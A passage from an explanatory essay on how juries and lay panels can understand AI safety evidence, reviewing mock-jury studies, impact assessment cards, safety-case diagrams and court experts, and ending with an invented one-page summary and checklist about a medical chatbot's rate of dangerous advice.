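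Counts can mislead people as well. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, studied 480 people who had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty. They watched a 70-minute video of a mock trial for bank robbery. The robber had left two hairs in a sweatshirt, and their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, so relatives on the mother's side share it, and it can't identify one person the way ordinary DNA can.

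The FBI's expert testified that the test would exclude 99.98 percent of white men, which left about six possible sources in the area. The defence's expert said the FBI should also have counted near matches, which raised the number to about 57. The defence lawyer then argued that the match was worthless because so many other men could have left the hairs, and 40 percent of the jurors agreed.

They were wrong, even on the defence's figures. Only about one innocent man in 500 would match, so a match multiplies the odds that the hairs are the defendant's by about 500. If the other evidence made those odds 1 to 1,000, the match would raise them to about 1 to 2. Those odds are too low to convict anyone, but the match is far from worthless. Few jurors called it worthless in their discussions. More often they argued that the other possible matches left a reasonable doubt, which is easier to defend.

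All these jurors heard both percentages and counts, so the study can't show which format is better. A sensible summary would give both, with the same denominator for every result. Otherwise, readers have to do arithmetic to compare a failure rate per 100 conversations with one per million.

### Notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

The same mock trial tested whether simple aids could help jurors understand the DNA evidence. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, divided the 480 people into 60 juries of eight, with ten juries for each combination of aids. Some jurors could take notes. Some could also send questions about the DNA evidence to experts who were on call. Others had a checklist that took them through the DNA issues step by step, or a notebook of materials about the evidence. Jurors answered eight factual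 questions before and after they deliberated, with these average scores:

| Aids | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |
| All juries | 5.63 | 5.83 |

Before deliberation, none of the aids made a significant difference. Afterwards, jurors with a checklist, a notebook or all four aids did significantly better than jurors who had only notes. But no group did significantly better than jurors with no aids, which is the more important comparison. Juries with all four aids scored only about a third of a question higher than those with none.

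Jurors who said they had used the checklist or notebook also did better than the rest, even after Dann and colleagues allowed for education. This is weak evidence that the aids caused the improvement, because people who choose to use them may be more conscientious in other ways. Notes and questions made no detectable difference in any comparison. Jurors nevertheless rated all four aids helpful.

Dann and colleagues suggest that checklists and notebooks may work better because they provide expert guidance, whereas notes and questions depend on the juror's initiative. This explanation is plausible and important for AI. Jurors who have never heard of a confound won't ask about one, but a checklist can include the question of whether the new chatbot and the old one were tested on the same questions. Whoever writes the checklist therefore has a lot of influence. A developer might write one that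 covers only how many tests the system passed, so both sides should be able to add questions.

After deliberation, the average score rose by a fifth of one question. Every jury deliberated, so some of this gain may have come from answering the questions a second time. Still, 77 percent of jurors said that deliberation had helped them understand the expert evidence. Education was more strongly and consistently linked to comprehension than anything else the researchers measured. *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) reports that 43 percent of these jurors had some work experience related to mathematics or science, so a panel may already include people who can help the others.

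Notes may be more useful in a trial that lasts for weeks than in this experiment, because jurors would have more to forget. The results also can't show whether a checklist makes jurors more sensitive to flaws, because every jury heard the same testimony.

### Cards in place of reports

Documents about AI systems are often long and full of jargon. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-page alternative. The card lists a system's purpose, the data it uses, its benefits and risks, what the developer has done about those risks, and how to report a problem. It also links to the full report.

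They tested the card on 235 people, made up of 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person considered two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. They read a card about one system and a full report about the other, and wrote an email supporting or opposing each system. The members of the public did better with the card on every measure:

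| Members of the public | Full report | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the email, out of 5 | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Arguments per email | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Average time taken | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 49 | 63 |
| Preferred this format | 30% | 70% |

Format mattered more than expertise. On average, members of the public who used the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who used the report. Those experts scored 2.31.

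But a writer could score highly without reaching the right conclusion. Two of the paper's authors graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave high marks for a clear recommendation and for specific arguments about subjects such as risks, benefits and data. The card covered those subjects under separate headings, which made a high score easier to get. A person could write an excellent email in favour of a dangerous system if the card left out the danger. To measure sensitivity, researchers would need to give some readers a card that described a flawed safety test and see whether they became less willing to support the system.

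A short document also has to leave things out, and some participants worried that the card was too simple for a difficult decision. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts found short descriptions of AI models easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them.

Evaluation Cards, the public tool that traces AI test scores to their sources, address the same problem with two views of each record. The research view lists technical details, such as the settings that differed between two tests. The default view, meant for regulators and other non-technical readers, has short notes on what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. If a record lacks the settings for a test, this view includes a plain-language note that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

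This could help a panel notice missing information, which lay readers often fail to do on their own. But the tool can't supply that information, and for half of the tests it covers, the available documentation fills less than 11 percent of the fields it checks. The tool also warns readers when two scores differ by more than 5 percent, without allowing for chance. On a small test, a model's score could easily vary that much from one day to the next, and a lay reader might take the warning as a sign of a mistake.

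The professionals Reuel and colleagues interviewed were generally positive about the cards, and one said they saved a huge amount of time. The researchers plan to test the cards' usability systematically. Those tests would be more informative for panels if they included potential jurors and checked whether the plain-language view changed their conclusions.

### Diagrams of a safety case

A developer can draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the supporting claims and evidence below. Barrett and colleagues recommend using visuals instead of text, where possible, to show executives with limited technical knowledge how confident they can be in a safety case. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that diagrams help lay readers find a weak argument.

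Evidence on other visual aids is mixed. In the Australian DNA experiment, adding pictures and animations to the tutorial did not improve learning overall, though it may have helped the people who understood least. In that group, over 80 percent convicted after a purely spoken tutorial, compared with 56 percent after the full multimedia version. The lower rate was close to that of better-informed jurors. *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* also cites earlier studies in which visual aids improved understanding, made no difference, or misled mock jurors into following visual cues that the testimony did not support.

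A safety case diagram might make it obvious that six claims all rest on one simulation. But it could also mislead a panel. A row of boxes, each marked "95% confident", may hide how much lower the confidence in the whole argument should be. The diagram would also leave out any danger that the developer forgot.

### Neutral experts and joint questioning

Even better documents still need someone to explain them. When each side calls its own expert, jurors may distrust both, so a court might appoint a neutral one. Brookings' *How to improve technical expertise for judges in AI-related litigation* recommends this for particularly complex AI cases, along with tutorials and technical advisers for judges. An adviser usually teaches the judge without testifying, while a court-appointed expert has to tell both sides what they found, and either side can cross-examine them. This makes the expert's mistakes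 easier to correct than an adviser's.

Brookings gives no evidence that any of these arrangements leads to more accurate decisions. The Australian experiment hints at how jurors might respond to a neutral expert, because its jurors heard only one scientific expert, whom nobody contradicted. The jurors who deferred most were those who understood least and had only a spoken explanation. This deference does no harm if the expert is right, but a neutral expert may share the field's mistakes, and the jurors most likely to defer would be the least able to notice them. Courts could reduce this risk by letting each side's experts respond.

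Courts can also question opposing experts together, a practice known as concurrent evidence. Each expert can answer the other directly, and the judge can ask them both the same question. This might quickly show whether they disagree about the test results or only about how patients will use the chatbot. It could also favour whichever expert is quicker and more confident in conversation.

The closest evidence on joint questioning comes from Jiang and colleagues' experiment, in which AI judges did better when their advisers cooperated. An expert paid by a developer may be less willing to cooperate. A mock trial could test joint questioning on people. One expert would rely on a flawed study, and researchers would compare jurors who heard the experts together with jurors who heard them separately.

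### A one-page summary for a panel

The following invented summary is about the night-time medical chatbot that Dr. Reed and Dr. Marsh disagree about. It gives every result as both a percentage and a count out of 10,000, includes a warning against a common overclaim, and ends with a checklist. The experiments provide some support for each feature, but nobody has tested them together. The panel would also get the full reports and a short tutorial.

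**How often does the chatbot give dangerous advice?**

"Dangerous" means that a patient who followed the advice could be seriously hurt.

| Test | Dangerous conversations | Expected in 10,000 similar conversations | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, two-minute conversations | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%) | 20 | 5 to 50 |
| Chatbot, one-hour conversations | 6 of 300 (2%) | 200 | 70 to 430 |
| Nurses, one-hour conversations | 3 of 300 (1%) | 100 | 20 to 290 |

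The developer ran the two-minute test and marked the answers itself. An outside auditor ran the one-hour tests, and the developer paid for them. The auditor's doctors did not know whether a nurse or the chatbot had written each answer.

The chatbot did worse in the one-hour test than in the two-minute test, but the tests used different questions, so length may not be the only reason. The difference between the chatbot and the nurses could be due to chance, but that does not prove that the chatbot is as safe as a nurse.

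Actors played all the patients. Nobody has yet measured how long real patients talk to the chatbot at night or how often they follow its advice.

*Where the experts disagree:* Dr. Reed expects most conversations to be short. Dr. Marsh expects the most worried patients to talk the longest.

*Before you vote, write down your answers to these questions:*

1. Which of the tests is most like the way patients will use the chatbot, and why?
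2. What else differed between the tests, apart from the length of the conversations?
3. Did the developer test other versions, or leave any results out? If the file doesn't tell you, ask.
4. What would patients do at night if they didn't have the chatbot?
5. How many dangerous conversations in 10,000 would you accept, and would your answer change if the true number were at the top of the range?
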